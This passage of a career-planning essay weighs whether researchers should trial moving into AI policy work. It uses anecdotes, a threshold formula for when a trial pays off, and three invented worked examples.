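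The developer was among the best in the class at anything quantitative, helped teach statistics, and sent a senior official summaries of AI safety research every couple of weeks. In the summer of 2025, the developer did a government internship. After graduating that October, the developer applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every organisation connected with the International AI Safety Report that was hiring. None offered an interview. A year after the internship ended, the developer had run out of energy and stopped.

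People who seemed well placed to judge had told the developer, "wow, you sound super-qualified." But praise is weaker evidence than an interview or a job offer, because an employer has to commit time to an interview and a salary to an offer. The developer could have applied for a few jobs before enrolling, or asked employers whether they would interview someone with that degree and no policy experience. The LinkedIn search showed that people with good jobs had taken the course, but not how many people had taken it and found no job.

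The failure doesn't show that the developer would have been bad at the work. There were few such jobs in Canada, and the developer thinks the prospect of public spending cuts should have been a warning. The developer had also expected employers to see the value of someone who could translate between researchers and officials, but many may not have noticed that they needed one.

A limit on applications would have helped. If a suitable candidate gets an interview from one application in ten, the chance of getting none from 20 applications is only about 12%, and from 30 it is 4%. After 20 to 30 rejections, an applicant should conclude that their chances are worse than one in ten and change the plan, for example by seeking policy experience in their current job. But if the true rate is one in 20, the chance of getting no interviews from 20 applications is 36%, so 20 rejections are weak evidence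 against that rate.

Another software engineer moved into AI policy much more easily. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, the engineer recalls expecting to need years of preparation but finding a job three months after leaving software, by accepting some trade-offs. The engineer describes it as the hardest job they had ever done and says it mainly taught them event planning and project management, with some policy research. When the job ended, the engineer was looking for a new project.

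Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told Qureshi (2026) that people without a background in AI can get into policy and similar work in "just a couple of months". The engineer's experience supports this and the developer's doesn't, but two volunteers' stories can't show how often people get in that quickly. The developer doesn't expect to regret trying, and warns readers not to generalise from one case.

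### When a trial pays

A trial is worth its cost if the likely gain afterwards is large enough. Let *C* be what the trial costs, *G* the yearly gain if the match turns out to be good, *T* the number of years the gain lasts, and *p* the chance of a good match. If the match is poor, the person goes back and loses only *C*. The expected gain is *p* × *G* × *T*, so the trial pays when:

*p > C ÷ (G × T)*

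If a trial uses up 3 units of value and a good match would yield 2 units a year for five years, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of a good match is above 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. It can therefore be sensible even if it will probably fail. This assumes that the trial always shows whether the match is good. If only 80% of good matches are identified, the threshold rises to 37.5%.

The rule also assumes that going back is free. If returning after a poor match costs a further *L* units, for example because research has moved on, the trial pays when:

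*p > (C + L) ÷ (G × T + L)*

The table keeps *C* at 3 and *G* at 2.

| Years of gain | Free return | Return costs 2 units | Return costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 83% | 89% |

If the gains lasted only a year and a half, the trial wouldn't be worthwhile even if a good match were certain. Gains that brief are a real possibility for someone who expects AI to transform society soon. In May 2026 Todd told Qureshi that several forecasters with good records saw a 10% chance of AI research being automated that year, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Suppose a year-long trial ends in December 2027, with a 60% chance that policy work can make a difference for only one more year and a 40% chance that it can for five. The expected length is then 2.6 years, and the threshold is 58%.

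But rules written just before research is automated might matter more than usual, which would raise *G*. A short window is also a reason for shorter trials. If a three-month fellowship meant giving up 0.75 units, the threshold would be only 14%.

The rule also shows why quick tests are worth doing. Suppose she has only a 20% chance of being a good match, below the 30% needed to justify a trial. She could first write a memo, which experts would praise 70% of the time if she is a good match and 30% of the time if she isn't. Praise would raise the chance of a good match to 37%, enough to justify the trial, and criticism would lower it to 10%. The memo's expected value is about 0.26 units, a good return on ten hours' work.

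### Nationality, place, pay and party

Some obstacles make *p* zero, and she can check for them in an afternoon. Most US federal jobs require American citizenship, while Britain's AI Security Institute hires foreigners for many technical posts. A foreign researcher in California may therefore be unable to take the CAISI job but able to do similar work in London.

Location and pay mostly affect *T*. Policy jobs cluster in a few capitals, and someone whose partner can't move there may leave a job she is good at. Someone who can live on a government salary for only two years before her savings run out should set *T* at 2, even if the work would stay useful for longer.

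In the US, party matters too, since a lawmaker's personal staff may lose their jobs at the next election. One party's offices can also be wary of hiring people who have worked for the other, so a first job in Congress may rule out some later ones. A civil service post or a job at a think tank with ties to both parties rules out fewer. Party matters less in Britain and Brussels, where most officials stay when governments change.

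Moving from research to policy may be easier than moving back. Policy employers can still value a research background years later, but laboratories look for recent results, and a researcher who has spent two years writing confidential memos has none to show. A quarter or fewer of the AAAS policy fellows return to their previous kind of work, though that doesn't show how many of the others tried to.

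Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's institute, was able to go back. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving after about two years to start a non-profit for alignment research. He gives family reasons for returning to California and calls the institute his favourite job so far. When he joined, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He now thinks he was wrong, because there was far more room for independent research than he had realised. He started out spending about 80% of his time on one research area and ended up spending 80% on broad advice, but he never stopped working on technical problems. He was eminent before he joined and is founding his own organisation, so his return is weak evidence that an ordinary researcher who needs a laboratory to hire her could do the same.

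If moving from research to policy is easier than the reverse, someone equally suited to both should usually start in research, because she can still switch later. This argument is weaker if she thinks there is little time to influence policy.

### Three people

This example applies the whole method to three invented people. The researcher with the CAISI offer is an American citizen considering a year's leave. A recent computer science graduate has a place on a three-month policy fellowship and would otherwise work in software and donate part of her salary. A mid-career biosecurity scientist in Britain could spend six months with a government team that tests whether AI models help people make pathogens. The yearly gain comes from the marginal-contribution formula, with chain effects set to zero. All the figures are guesses of the kind each person would have to make.

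| Input | Researcher | Graduate | Biosecurity scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly policy work, if the match is good | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Next-best candidate's policy work | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Yearly loss to old work | 1 (10 − 9) | 0.3 | 1.5 (4 − 2.5) |
| Yearly gain, *G* | 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Cost of trial, *C* | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Years of gain, *T* | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Cost of going back, *L* | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Threshold | 23% | 50% | 52% |
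| Chance of a good match, *p* | 50% | 20% | 35% |

The researcher should take the leave. Research would lose one unit that year and another to the disruption, counting nothing for what she might achieve at CAISI during the leave. Halving the number of useful years would raise her threshold only to 43%. Her decision depends most on her successor in research. If the successor would produce 8 units instead of 9, the yearly gain falls to 2, the loss from the trial rises to 3, and the threshold rises to 44%, which she still passes. At 7 units the threshold is 100%, so she should stay. She should find out who would take over her work before she spends more time wondering whether she would like Washington.

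For the graduate, *p* includes the chance of finding a job afterwards. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the work suits her and a one-in-three chance that the fellowship leads to a post, so *p* is 20%. The trial would lose only 0.25 units, through missed donations and a later start in software, but on these figures it isn't worth doing, because a runner-up would do the policy job almost as well. Halving that loss would lower the threshold only to 25%. If the runner-up would produce 1 unit instead of 1.6, the threshold falls to 7%, and for a post that would otherwise stay empty it is 3%. She should look for jobs that other graduates can't or won't take, perhaps because of an unfashionable location or a language requirement she meets, and use the fellowship to prepare for one.

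The scientist would be hard to replace in policy, since few people can judge a model's answers about pathogens. She would lose only 1 unit by doing the trial, 0.75 from half a year's lost research and 0.25 from learning how to test models. But if she gives up her post and the match is poor, she expects to spend four years rebuilding her research group, losing 1.5 units a year. That makes the threshold 52%, which is higher than the 35% chance she gives herself of a good match. Extending the useful period from three years to five would lower the threshold only to 38%. If her employer agrees to hold her post, she loses nothing by going back and the threshold drops to 13%.

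She should therefore ask for a secondment before she considers resigning. If her employer refuses, she could offer to spend a week checking the questions in one of the government team's existing tests. If good and poor matches each succeed at this task as often as in the memo example, a favourable verdict would raise her chance of being a good match to 56%, just enough to justify leaving without a guarantee that she could return to her current job.
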